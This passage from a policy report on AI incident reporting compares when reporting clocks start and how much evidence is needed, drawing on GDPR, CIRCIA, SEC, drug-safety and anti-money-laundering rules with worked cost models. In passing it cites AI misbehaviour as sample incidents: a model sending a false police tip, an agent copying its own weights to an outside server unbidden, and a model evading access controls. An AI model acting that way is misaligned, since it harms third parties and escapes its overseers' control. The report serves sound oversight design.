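The organisation needs this certainty only about whether a breach happened, not about its cause or extent. For example, a company that loses an unencrypted USB stick may never find out whether a stranger read the files. The EDPB still considers the company aware from the moment it realises the stick is gone, because it has certainly lost the data on it.

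Before that point, the EDPB allows a short investigation. When a customer or journalist warns a company of a possible breach, or its own systems detect one, the company may check whether the breach is real and does not count as aware while it checks. The EDPB's guidelines set no number of days for this, but the EDPB expects the company to start as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to finish soon after the first alert. The company can then use the 72 hours to assess the risk to the people affected and decide whether it must notify. A fuller investigation can continue after that.

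The EDPB says that if a company fails to act on an alert promptly and a breach turns out to have occurred, a regulator could treat the delay as a failure to notify. The developer in the example could probably justify spending two days on log analysis, but would have more trouble explaining why nobody read the alert for five days.

The guidelines leave a gap where a contractor holds the data. The contractor must tell its client about a breach without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed limit, and the EDPB considers the client aware only once the contractor has told it. If a contractor takes ten days to tell its client, the regulator may not hear until day 13, even though the client reported on time. An AI developer that hires outside firms to test its models could face the same problem, so a drafter should either set a deadline for contractors or treat the developer as aware as soon as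 its contractor is.

These rules may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position on data protection and cyber reporting, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The proposals would lengthen deadlines and reconsider which breaches organisations must report, according to DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but as of early November no obligation had changed.

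### "Reasonable belief" in the US cyber rule

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) uses a similar test. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it has occurred. New York's AI law uses nearly the same wording, so the interpretation by CISA, the federal agency that implements CIRCIA, is useful to AI developers, though it does not bind New York.

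In its proposed rule, CISA declined to define "reasonably believes", because the moment a company forms that belief depends on the facts of each incident. But it said a company may first need some preliminary analysis, perhaps to rule out a harmless explanation. In most cases this should take "hours, not days", and the company must begin it as soon as reasonably practicable. The belief would generally form among technical experts rather than executives, so a company couldn't delay the clock by waiting for a board meeting.

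Several companies and trade groups had argued that a company has a reasonable belief only once it has confirmed the incident. CISA disagreed because it considers belief a much lower threshold than confirmation. It expects that companies will rarely, if ever, need to finish an extended investigation before forming a reasonable belief. A rule can set the threshold even lower. The US Defense Department's rule for its contractors covers incidents involving activities that "may have" occurred, according to a commentary on JD Supra.

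The EDPB's "reasonable degree of certainty" and CISA's "reasonable belief" may start the clock at about the same time in practice, although the EDPB's wording sounds stricter. Under both standards, a company can make a quick check before the clock starts but can't wait until it has all the facts. CISA's guidance is easier to apply because it gives an approximate length for the check.

CIRCIA also starts one clock from an event. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed to count from when the company sends the money, not from when the criminals receive it, partly because the payer can easily establish that date. If the money passes through intermediaries, the earliest transfer would count. The payment is a good starting point because the reporter makes it and cannot fail to notice it. An AI rule could do the same for acts such as withdrawing a model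 because of an incident.

No one knows yet how CIRCIA's test works in practice, because the rule is not final. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

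### The minimum valid case in drug safety

Drug safety rules avoid much of the argument about belief. A drug company's clock starts when it has the four items that make up a minimum valid case: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspected drug. PharmaNow's *GVP Module VI ICSR Reporting EU* describes these as the criteria a report must meet under EU guidelines.

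Each item is easy to satisfy. Oracle's *Minimum Requirement for Electronic Report Generation*, part of the manual for a drug-safety program, counts a patient as identifiable from initials, age or sex alone, and a reporter from initials, address or qualifications. A phone call from a nurse reporting that a 60-year-old man developed a rash while taking a named drug would therefore start the clock, even if the nurse knew nothing about the dose or the man's other illnesses.

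This low starting point is easy to audit. An inspector can check whether the email or call record contains the four items and compare its date with the date of the company's report. Software can run much of the same check field by field. An inspector would have to read internal messages and interview staff to establish when a company formed a reasonable belief, and could still end up in a dispute.

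However, a report can then fall due when the company knows almost nothing. This may be one reason so many of the manufacturers' reports to the FDA were incomplete. The company also has to process many cases in which the drug turns out not to have caused the harm.

An AI version might require an identifiable model, an identifiable source, a described event and a suspected link between the model and the event. Drafters would have to decide whether the source can be a machine. In the invented incident, the monitor's alert of 3 March probably contained all four items. The clock would start that day if an automated alert counts, and on 8 March if a person has to read it. Drug companies mostly hear about reactions from people, who leave out what seems trivial. A developer's monitors may produce thousands of alerts, and treating each one as a valid case would overwhelm the regulator.

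### The SEC's clock and the finding of materiality

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose one of the latest possible starting points. Since December 2023, most public companies have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of *determining* that it is material. They do so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events to investors. Information is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In the invented case, the executives made that finding on Wednesday 7 April, so the disclosure would be due on Tuesday 13 April, six weeks after the event.

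Many of the early filers disclosed before their clock had started, though a drafter might expect companies to use such a rule to delay. The SEC had said when it adopted the rule that a company owes no disclosure under Item 1.05 until it finds an incident material. Many filings in the first five months stated that the company had not yet made that finding, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents*. In an article republished by Mondaq as *SEC Staff Makes Clear That Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures Under Item 1.05*, the law firm Goodwin found that none of the early filers had called its incident material.

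These filings are weak evidence that the materiality clock works. They come only from companies that chose to disclose, and a company that postponed its materiality finding would not appear in them. Some early filers may have feared that the SEC would later call them late. Others may have wanted to disclose the incident before the news leaked.

On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked companies to use Item 1.05 of Form 8-K only for cybersecurity incidents they had found to be material. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Item 1.05 is for Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024) explains that companies could disclose other incidents voluntarily elsewhere on the form, for example under Item 8.01, "Other Events". NYU's *SEC Staff Provides Guidance on Cyber Form 8-K Reporting* reports the staff's worry that if every incident appeared under Item 1.05,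 investors would mistake minor incidents for material ones and material incidents for minor ones. A company that files under Item 8.01 and later finds the incident material has four business days from that finding to file under Item 1.05.

Companies appear to have followed the advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024. Of these, 26 used the voluntary item, which has no materiality deadline, and 15 used the mandatory one. Investors can now tell the two kinds of disclosure apart more easily, but the count doesn't show whether they hear about material incidents any sooner.

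The rule was still in use in mid-2026, but it may not last. River Financial Corp filed an Item 1.05 disclosure on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times within five weeks, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of data on company filings. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly. Two SEC commissioners opposed the rule when the SEC adopted it in 2023, and a law firm's commentary on LexBlog links the doubts about its future to the Commission's new leadership and Republican-appointed majority.

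Materiality suits a rule meant for investors, but it would be a poor trigger for AI safety reports. It measures the effect on the company, and the people an AI system harms are often outsiders. A very large developer could truthfully conclude that an incident that injured several strangers made no difference to its finances.

### How the choice of clock can fail

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident can reward the company for not looking. Suppose one developer reads its alerts every day and another reads them once a month. Both can meet the deadline, but the second reports weeks later, and if it never reads its alerts, it never has to report. The first developer also files more reports, so it may look more dangerous. When one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the company did not detect it until late September,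 as Hoefer recounts, so a deadline counted from detection would not have shortened most of the delay.

The other danger is that the reporter can control when the clock starts. A company makes its own finding of cause or materiality, often in a meeting that it can reschedule. If the executives in the example met on 5 May instead of 7 April, the SEC deadline would move from 13 April to 11 May, even though the incident was the same. The SEC's rule does tell companies to decide on materiality without unreasonable delay after discovery, but then the regulator has to argue about what was unreasonable, and a fixed deadline should prevent that kind of dispute.

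A clock that starts at reasonable belief is harder to manipulate, because logs and messages show what the staff knew. It still gives a company some reason to keep its experts from writing down their conclusions.

### Remedies and their costs

Under a rule of *constructive knowledge*, the law treats a company as knowing what it would have known with reasonable care. The EDPB's warning about ignored alerts has a similar effect. In the example, a regulator might decide that a careful developer would have read the alert within a day and reached a reasonable belief two days later. The 72 hours would then start on 6 March instead of 10 March.

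Starting the clock when a company should have known about an incident removes much of the benefit of ignoring warning signs, but it makes the deadline less certain. A warning that seems obvious after an accident may have been one of hundreds that week, and regulators and courts will judge it with hindsight. Cautious companies may respond by reporting every doubtful alert. The regulator also needs evidence of what the company could have found, and won't have it if the company kept no logs.

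A *monitoring duty* addresses that problem by requiring companies to look for incidents. The GDPR requires appropriate technical and organisational measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. The EDPB treats poor security and failure to notify as separate infringements, so a regulator can penalise a company for both. For AI developers, such a duty could specify which agent actions to log, how long to keep the logs and how soon a person must review a serious alert.

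Monitoring costs money, which is a heavier burden for a small developer than a large one, and it can intrude on privacy. The EDPB notes that logs may be personal data about the people whose actions they record, and logs of conversations with an AI model could be far more revealing. A company can also fully meet the duty and still miss incidents that its monitors were not built to catch.

A *long-stop date* is a final deadline that applies regardless of what the company has concluded. The outer limits in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act work roughly this way, but they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long detection takes. To do that, the deadline has to run from the event or the first alert.

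Counting from the event gives an objective date, but it can discourage reporting. A developer that discovers an incident after the long-stop deadline has passed is already in breach, so it has a reason to keep quiet. The rule would need to give such a developer a few days after discovery to report without a penalty for lateness.

Counting from the first alert avoids this, since the company has at least had a warning. With a long-stop of 21 days, the report on the invented incident would be due by 24 March, ten days before the 72-hour limit from a finding of cause. But starting the clock at the first alert also leads to more reports of false alarms. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 10,000 alerts a year and staff resolve all but 100 within 21 days. If five of those 100 turn out to be real incidents, the other 95 reports will be false alarms. The developer can avoid those reports by investigating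 faster or by closing alerts without a proper look, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the closed alerts.

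## How certain the reporter must be

A developer is often unsure whether an event needs a report. An engineer may see signs that an agent sent data to an outside server but be unable to rule out a logging error. Or the company may know that someone was hurt but not whether its model played a part. The evidence threshold determines how much of this doubt the developer must resolve before reporting.

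### A threshold from two costs

Suppose an event has probability *p* of being real, meaning that it happened and that the AI system caused it. Let *k* be the cost of handling a report that turns out to be false, including the time of both the developer and the authority. Let *h* be the loss from missing a real event. Silence then has an expected cost of *ph*, and reporting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*k*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*k*, which rearranges to

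p > k/(k + h).

If missing a real event does 50 times as much harm as handling a false report, the developer should report once the probability that the event is real passes 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If it does only five times as much harm, the threshold is 17 per cent, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1 per cent. The EU AI Act follows the same logic in requiring less evidence after a death than after other serious harm. A "more likely than not" standard would be right only if missing a real event did no more harm than handling a false report.

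Both *h* and *k* are easy to misjudge. *h* includes only harm that a report could still prevent, so a death that has already happened counts only to the extent that a report might prevent another. *k* can be larger than it looks. According to FDAnews' *FDA Estimates Annual IND Safety Reports at 25,000*, companies running drug trials once spent 809,000 hours a year on a little over 25,000 safety reports and follow-ups, or about 32 hours each.

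The probability that an event is reportable also depends on both whether an injury occurred and whether the model caused it. A developer that is 60 per cent sure an injury occurred, and 50 per cent sure that its model caused any such injury, is only 30 per cent sure that the event is reportable. A rule that requires "reasonable belief" in each part separately would treat this case differently from one that requires it for both together, so drafters should specify which applies.

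### What the threshold does to the reports

A model from signal detection theory can be used to estimate how many real events each threshold would miss. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 1,000 candidate events in a year, of which 20 are real. Staff score each event on the strength of the evidence. Scores for false alarms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for real events follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation, so the two groups overlap. The developer reports every event that scores above the threshold.

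| Cut-off | Real events reported (of 20) | All reports | Share of reports that are real | Probability that an event exactly at the cut-off is real | Total cost if *h* = 50*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 319 | 5% | 1.4% | 461*k* |
| 1.5 | 10 | 75 | 13% | 6% | 565*k* |
| 2.5 | 3 | 9 | 34% | 22% | 847*k* |

At the middle cut-off of 1.5, for example, 10 of the 20 real events score above the cut-off and are reported. About 6.7 per cent of the other 980 do too, which gives 65 false reports. The total cost is 50*k* for each of the 10 missed events plus *k* for each false report.

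The strictest cut-off produces the best-looking reports but has the highest cost, because it misses 17 of the 20 real events. The cost is lowest at a cut-off of about 0.74, where an event's probability of being real is 1/51, the value given by the formula. The developer would then send about 242 reports, and more than nine in ten would be false. A regulator that judged the developer by its share of informative reports would conclude that it was doing badly.

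The 22 per cent in the last row is also lower than many people would expect. Real events are so rare among the candidates that even strong evidence leaves considerable doubt. To be more than 50 per cent sure, the developer would need a cut-off of about 3.3. It would then file about one report a year and catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 real events.

### How investigation changes the trade

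Investigation separates real events from the rest more clearly. Suppose two weeks of log analysis raises the mean score of real events from 1.5 to 3, while the mean for the rest stays at 0. A cut-off of 1.5 now produces 84 reports, which include 19 of the 20 real events, and a cut-off of 2.5 produces 20 reports, which include 14 real events.

The developer can therefore catch the same number of real events either by reporting on weaker evidence or by waiting longer. To catch 17 on the first day, it must use a cut-off of 0.5 and send 319 reports. If it waits two weeks, it can raise the cut-off to 2 and catch 17 with only 39 reports. If a drafter sets both a short deadline and a high threshold, most real events will go unreported because they will not have produced enough evidence by the time the report is due.

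In the model, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. With *h* at 50*k* and the best cut-off in each case, the investigation reduces the total cost by roughly 316*k*, from about 449*k* to about 132*k*. The developer would still report about 19 real events, but two weeks late. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the delay does less than about 17*k* of harm per event, which is a third of *h*. For a stolen model or an agent still at large, a two-week delay could easily lose more than a third of the benefit of a prompt report. For a slow pattern of bad medical advice, it might lose very little. These figures leave out the cost of the investigation itself, which would strengthen the case for reporting early.

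### Why higher fines can produce worse information

The cost rule describes what would be best for everyone, but a company also considers how reporting or staying silent would affect it. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this problem for banks, which must tell the authorities about transactions that may be money laundering. Banks pay a fine for failing to report a transaction that prosecutors later prove to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

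In a hypothetical example of the model, a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 20 of which are laundering. Its monitoring flags 90 per cent of the laundering transfers (18) and 10 per cent of the legitimate ones (98). Each report costs the bank €100 to prepare, and the authority discovers one in ten of the laundering cases the bank does not report.

A flagged transfer has a 15.5 per cent chance of being laundering. With a fine of €100,000, not reporting it has an expected cost of 0.155 × 0.1 × €100,000, or about €1,550. A report costs €100, so the bank files one. An unflagged transfer has only a 0.23 per cent chance of being laundering, and not reporting it has an expected cost of about €23, so the bank doesn't file a report. The authority receives 116 reports, which its investigators can use to decide which transfers to examine.

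If the legislature raises the fine to €1 million, not reporting an unflagged transfer costs the bank about €226 on average. The bank then saves money by reporting every transfer. The authority receives 1,000 reports, of which 2 per cent concern laundering. It already knew that rate, so the reports don't help it decide where to look.

In this example the change comes at a fine of about €442,000. If monitoring costs €20 per transfer, a fine below about €18,000 would make it cheaper for the bank to skip monitoring and pay the occasional penalty. Prosecutions therefore rise with fines at first and later fall, a pattern Takáts calls an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax revenue to tax rates.

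Two of the model's results are counterintuitive. First, Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and is more likely to catch a bank that doesn't report. In the example, if the authority discovered one in five unreported cases instead of one in ten, the upper limit would halve to about €221,000. Second, cheaper reporting makes the problem worse, because the cost of a report is the only thing that restrains a bank that fears being fined. The 2006 draft of the article proposes a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry. It also proposes a period free of fines for banks with good records, a kind of safe harbour. A developer that uses AI to write its incident reports will have very low reporting costs, so the second result could matter more for AI than it did for banks in 2006.

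The model depends on strong assumptions, including that the authority sees only whether a report exists, not how strong the bank's evidence is. If reports contain the evidence, investigators can sort them by strength, and extra weak reports do less damage. The Dutch financial intelligence unit, FIU-the Netherlands, has moved in this direction. According to its *Transaction description now mandatory*, it now rejects reports based on suspicion unless they describe the transaction. An AI developer can attach logs and could also estimate the probability that the event is real.

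Takáts also assumes that banks report honestly on other people's crimes. A bank may lose a customer by reporting, but it does not usually implicate itself, whereas a frontier developer may. A fine large enough to make a bank report everything might therefore be barely enough to make a developer report what it should.

### What the banking data show

The evidence for crying wolf is suggestive but far from conclusive. The 2006 draft records that the number of suspicious activity reports from US banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. These trends fit the model, but prosecutions can fall for many reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities, and the data do not follow individual banks.

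A better-designed study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), points the other way. It compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Italian banks may have been below the point at which pressure starts to do harm. Inspections also differ from fines because an inspector can see whether a bank monitors properly as well as whether it reports.

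The Netherlands offers a test of what happens when reporting criteria change. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the financial intelligence unit decides which are suspicious enough to pass to investigators. In 2005 the government raised banks' reporting threshold for certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000. It also gave more weight to a "subjective" criterion, which covers any transaction the firm has reason to connect with money laundering or terrorist financing.

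Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that Dutch reports, excluding money transfers, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. Reports by US banks nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, even though the United States had also given banks more discretion. The Dutch unit judged 48 per cent of the banks' reports suspicious in 2007, and convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference between the two countries mainly to penalties and legal culture. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and most were far smaller, while several banks in the United States had paid between $24 million and $80 million.

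This is consistent with Takáts, but each part has other explanations. Raising the fixed amount would have reduced the number of reports even if banks had not changed their judgement. The comparison also leaves out money transfers, which made up 88 per cent of all Dutch reports in 2007. With them included, the total rose that year, because two large transfer companies had come under the law. Unger and van Waarden give no figure from before 2005 for the share of reports judged suspicious, so their claim that quality improved rests mostly on convictions. But money laundering became a separate offence in the Netherlands only in 2001, so convictions would probably have risen anyway as cases reached the courts.

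Dutch banks filed 5,900 reports in 2007 and 534,103 in 2024, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* (2025). DNB, the Dutch central bank, says banks' reports rose sharply as they stepped up their efforts to comply with the law. All Dutch firms together filed 3,055,362 reports in 2025, and the unit declared 92,043 transactions suspicious (FIU-Nederland's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026)). That is 3 per cent of the number of reports, compared with 21 per cent in 2007. The figures are not strictly comparable, because firms bundle transactions differently and a transaction declared suspicious in 2025 may come from an earlier year's report. A single instruction from a supervisor can also change the totals. Reports from credit card companies rose from 10,771 in 2023 to 421,189 in 2024 after the central bank told them to report all forms of fraud, if necessary retroactively.

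The Dutch figures are more useful for comparing two kinds of threshold that operate side by side. In 2025, firms filed 60 per cent of reports because a transaction met a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, and 40 per cent because they were suspicious themselves. But FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) shows that reports based on suspicion accounted for about 87 per cent of the transactions the unit declared suspicious, which made them roughly ten times as likely as fixed-criterion reports to lead to that finding. Part of this gap arises because analysts have more information when a firm explains its reasons. The unit still uses fixed-criterion reports to add detail to existing investigations, for instance about a suspect's purchases.

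The Dutch system also divides the decision between the firm, which applies a low threshold, and a public agency with access to police, tax and company records, which applies a higher one. This makes sense when the agency holds information that the reporter lacks, though Unger and van Waarden note that combining so many records somewhat reduces citizens' privacy. The division will end in 2027, when EU law will start requiring Dutch institutions to judge for themselves whether a transaction is suspicious before they report it, according to Projective Group's *EU AML framework alert*.

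### The FDA's "reasonable possibility"

Drug trials provide the most direct evidence on what happens when a regulator raises an evidence threshold. The FDA requires a trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, to send expedited reports of certain adverse events to the agency and to all the investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site. By 2010 the FDA and the investigators were receiving large numbers of uninformative reports. Many concerned events that the patients' disease had probably caused, or that are common in such patients with or without the drug, such as strokes among the elderly.

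In September 2010 the FDA issued a rule to reduce them. A sponsor must report an event if it is serious, unexpected and a *suspected* adverse reaction, which means there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The rule defines this as evidence to suggest a causal relationship, so a sponsor should not report an event merely because it cannot rule out the drug as the cause. The sponsor makes the judgement, even if the investigator who treated the patient disagrees, because the sponsor can see data from all its trials. The same reasoning favours giving the decision to an AI developer, which sees many deployments, rather than to a customer that sees only its own.

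Merck's chief safety officer expected full compliance to cut individual reports to the FDA and US investigators by more than 90 per cent, according to slides for CTTI's *IND Safety Advancement Project Expert Meeting* (2015). CTTI is a partnership of regulators, companies and researchers.

The expected cut in reports did not happen, at least in cancer trials. In *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) studied submissions to the FDA office that oversees cancer and blood drugs. The office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014, and the number per drug programme rose slightly after the new rule. The team also audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and found 22 (14 per cent) informative. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 9 and 20 per cent.

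Mezher recounts that more than half of the reports concerned reactions the sponsor had already listed as expected. Only 38 met all three of the rule's criteria, and 16 of those described events that were likely in such patients anyway, which leaves the 22 informative reports. "Informative" here therefore means roughly that the report belonged in the system under the rule. The share of reports that changed what an official believed or did may have been lower still, since that is a harder test.

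There is no comparable audit from before 2010, so this one can't show whether the share of informative reports rose or fell. But the slight rise in volume is strong evidence that the new wording alone did not make sponsors more selective. They still faced legal liability for missing a hazard and little penalty for reporting too much, the same imbalance as in Takáts's model. Jarow and colleagues also blamed unclear thresholds and the lack of common international rules. A company that must report an event in Europe or Japan may find it easier and safer to send the same report to the FDA.

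Some sponsors did change their reporting. Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer who worked on the audit, said in 2017 that companies that had invested in complying with the rule had seen a "drastic reduction" in their reports, though Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017), which records her remark, gives no figures. The FDA had been sending individual sponsors examples of their own uninformative reports, which may have influenced them more than the rule's definitions did. An AI regulator could do the same with little effort while there are few developers.

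The excess reports also affected the people who had to read them. CTTI surveyed 47 investigators and 154 other staff at trial sites, and about 80 per cent of the sites received more than 20 reports a month. Of the investigators, 68 per cent said the lead investigator reviewed every report, but only 49 per cent of the staff agreed. In longer interviews with 13 people, all but one described lead investigators signing the reports, typically without reading them. None of the 13 had ever used a report to make a trial safer. This group is small and probably not typical, but it suggests a weakness in the simple cost rule. The rule treats *k*, the cost of each false report, as fixed, but once false reports lead people to stop reading, they miss the real reports too.

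### Comparing groups when single cases are unclear

The 2010 rule has a second remedy, for events that cannot be interpreted individually. A single case is enough to report when the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. But a single heart attack in a 75-year-old is almost no evidence that the drug caused it. For such events, the sponsor should compare how often they occur in patients who take the drug and in those who do not, and report them only if the difference suggests that the drug is responsible.

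Suppose 1,000 older patients take a new drug and 1,000 take a placebo. Twenty people in the drug group and ten in the placebo group have heart attacks. About half of the heart attacks in the drug group are probably due to the drug, though no doctor could say which ones. If the drug had no effect, a split at least this uneven against it would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. Comparing the groups gives the FDA one report of a likely hazard, where case-by-case reporting would have given it up to 20 separate accounts of heart attacks in older patients.

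The usual standards of statistical proof are too strict for this purpose, because the aim is to find a possible hazard early and a false alarm does less harm than a missed hazard. CTTI had advised sponsors not to rely on p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if the drug did nothing, and not to require stronger evidence when they compare many kinds of event at once. The comparison creates a practical problem, because someone has to know which patients received the drug while the trial is still running. CTTI recommended giving that job to a committee kept separate from the people who run the trial.

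Sponsors also need to decide in advance which events they will analyse this way. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (Bonomi, Stuccio and colleagues, 2020) lists serious events that doctors should anticipate in lung cancer patients whatever drug they take. An agreed list gives a sponsor some protection if a regulator later asks why it did not report a particular case.

The FDA has kept this approach. In December 2025 it finalised its June 2021 draft guidance on safety reporting in trials (FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities*, 2025). The changes included revised methods for aggregate analysis, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The guidance only makes recommendations, and sponsors' binding duty is still set by the regulation. It gives a sponsor 15 calendar days to report from when it *determines* that the information qualifies (current text in the eCFR,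 the online code of federal regulations), so a sponsor that is slow to analyse its data also gets a later deadline.

Some AI harms pose the same problem as the heart attacks. Among the millions of users of a popular chatbot, some will have a mental health crisis in any given week, whatever the chatbot does. A report on one of them may reveal an appalling conversation, but it often can't establish that the person would otherwise have been safe. A developer that gives a new model version to a randomly chosen half of its users could compare the number of crises in the two halves. Without random assignment the comparison is weaker, because people who choose a new product may differ from those who don't. Comparisons across several developers would include more cases, but pooling their data would raise further problems.

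Other AI incidents are more like Stevens-Johnson syndrome. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside server without instruction, there is no background rate to compare it with, and a single case should be enough to justify a report. A reporting rule could list both kinds of incident, with periodic rate comparisons for those that have a background rate and individual reports for those that don't.

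### How differently people read "reasonable"

Legislatures rarely write a probability into a reporting duty. They use phrases such as "reasonable belief" and "reasonable likelihood", and leave each reporter to interpret them. Similarly, the law in the United States has long required doctors to report a "reasonable suspicion" of child abuse.

Levi and Brown (2005), in *Reasonable suspicion*, asked paediatricians in Pennsylvania what "reasonable suspicion" meant to them and received 1,249 replies, a response rate of 61 per cent. The answers varied so widely that Levi and Brown questioned whether doctors apply the threshold in any coherent or consistent way. When the doctors explained the phrase in their own words, their explanations fell into four groups. *What Is Reasonable Suspicion of Child Abuse?* found that the type of explanation varied with a doctor's age, gender and experience of reporting,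 among other things, but not with expertise in child abuse. Levi and Whitehead (2008), in *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting*, surveyed members of an international society of child abuse experts and found that they didn't agree among themselves either.

No one appears to have asked AI developers the same question about "reasonable likelihood", the phrase in the EU AI Act. Developers are far fewer than paediatricians and can take legal advice before deciding, so they may agree more closely. But they have a financial interest in the answer, and lawyers at different firms could defend very different readings.

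The next table uses the signal-detection example to show how much the interpretation of the phrase matters. It applies four possible meanings to the 1,000 candidate events, before any further investigation.

| Probability that the developer requires | Real events reported (of 20) | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 238 |
| 10% | 7 | 37 |
| 25% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | Fewer than 1 | 1 |

If two honest developers had identical products, the one that read the phrase as 10 per cent would file 37 reports, and the one that read it as 50 per cent would file one. A regulator that compared the totals would probably investigate the one that filed 37.

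Levi suggests giving reporters an approximate numerical threshold. In Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases*, he predicts that this would bring "better agreement — not perfect, but better". The same should hold for AI, though a threshold is useful only to the extent that reporters can estimate the probability. Two engineers could accept a threshold of 10 per cent and still disagree about whether a strange log entry reaches it, especially when neither knows how often such entries turn out to be real incidents.

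The European Commission or a state regulator could clarify the threshold by publishing a dozen short descriptions of incidents and marking which ones a developer must report. A drafter could also replace a probability threshold with a fact that an inspector can check, as drug safety rules do when they start the reporting period once a company has four basic items of information. For the most serious harms, the law could require a report unless the developer has found a specific reason to rule out its system as a cause. This would set a very low threshold without requiring anyone to estimate a probability.

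### When a low threshold works

The experience of banks and drug companies supports high thresholds less strongly for AI incidents, because there are few frontier developers and the events that current laws cover are rare. An authority that receives 50 doubtful reports a year can read them all carefully, whereas the FDA's cancer office received about that many every day.

Severe hazards also lower the threshold. If a missed event could lead to dozens of deaths, *h* might be thousands of times *k*, and the cost rule would call for a report on very thin evidence. Waiting for proof is a particularly bad policy for a hazard that has never occurred before. Nobody has a background rate or known mechanism to reason from, so proof may come only after more people are harmed.

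Several weak reports can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a certain model can evade a common type of access control. A developer then reports an unusual event that is four times as likely if the model can do this as if it can't. The odds rise from 1 in 49 to 4 in 49, a probability of only 7.5 per cent. After three such reports of independent events, the odds are 64 to 49 and the probability is 57 per cent. If the law had required each developer to be 50 per cent sure before reporting, the authority would have received none of the three. The calculation fails if the events are not independent, for instance if all three reports come from the same faulty monitoring tool.

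The remaining condition is that someone can sort the reports with little effort. Suppose an authority has time to read 100 reports a year, and the developer in the signal-detection example has not yet investigated. With a cut-off of 1.5, the authority receives 75 reports, reads them all and finds 10 real events. With a cut-off of 0.5, it receives 319 reports. If it reads 100 of them at random, it finds about five real events. If the reports include enough evidence for the authority to rank them and read the strongest 100, it finds about 11. It also has the other 219 on file in case a later report resembles one of them.

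## How long the deadline should be: evidence from data breaches

A deadline limits how much harm can happen before anyone outside the company responds. It also limits what the company can know when it reports. The right length therefore depends on how fast the harm grows and how fast an investigation produces useful facts.

### Weighing delay against missing facts

Suppose an authority acts on a single report. A report that arrives on the day of discovery contains so little information that the authority's response leads to a loss of 100 units in wasted effort and avoidable harm. Every three days of investigation halve that loss, but each day of waiting adds some further harm. The table gives the total loss for three reporting times.

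| Harm per day of delay | Report at once | Report after 3 days | Report after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 53 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 153 |
| 30 | 100 | 140 | 453 |

If delay causes a loss of 1 unit a day, the best time to report is about day 14. At 10 units a day, it is between days 3 and 4, and above 23 units the company should report at once. The numbers are invented, but they show why one deadline for every kind of incident will be too long for some and too short for others. A follow-up report would ease the conflict between speed and detail, because the first report could then be short.

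To set a deadline this way, a drafter needs to know how long investigations take and how much harm each day of delay causes. Research on data breaches provides some evidence on how long investigations take, but very little on the harm from delay.

### How much of the delay a deadline can remove

Bisogni (2020), in *Information availability and data breaches*, collected 445 letters that US organisations sent to customers in 2014 after losing their data. The letters came from the websites of the attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, in California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont. Many gave the date of the breach, the date of its discovery or both, so Bisogni could calculate the average length of each stage. The last column below is a rough estimate, from those averages, of how much of the time between breach and notice would disappear if every organisation sent its letter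 three days after discovery.

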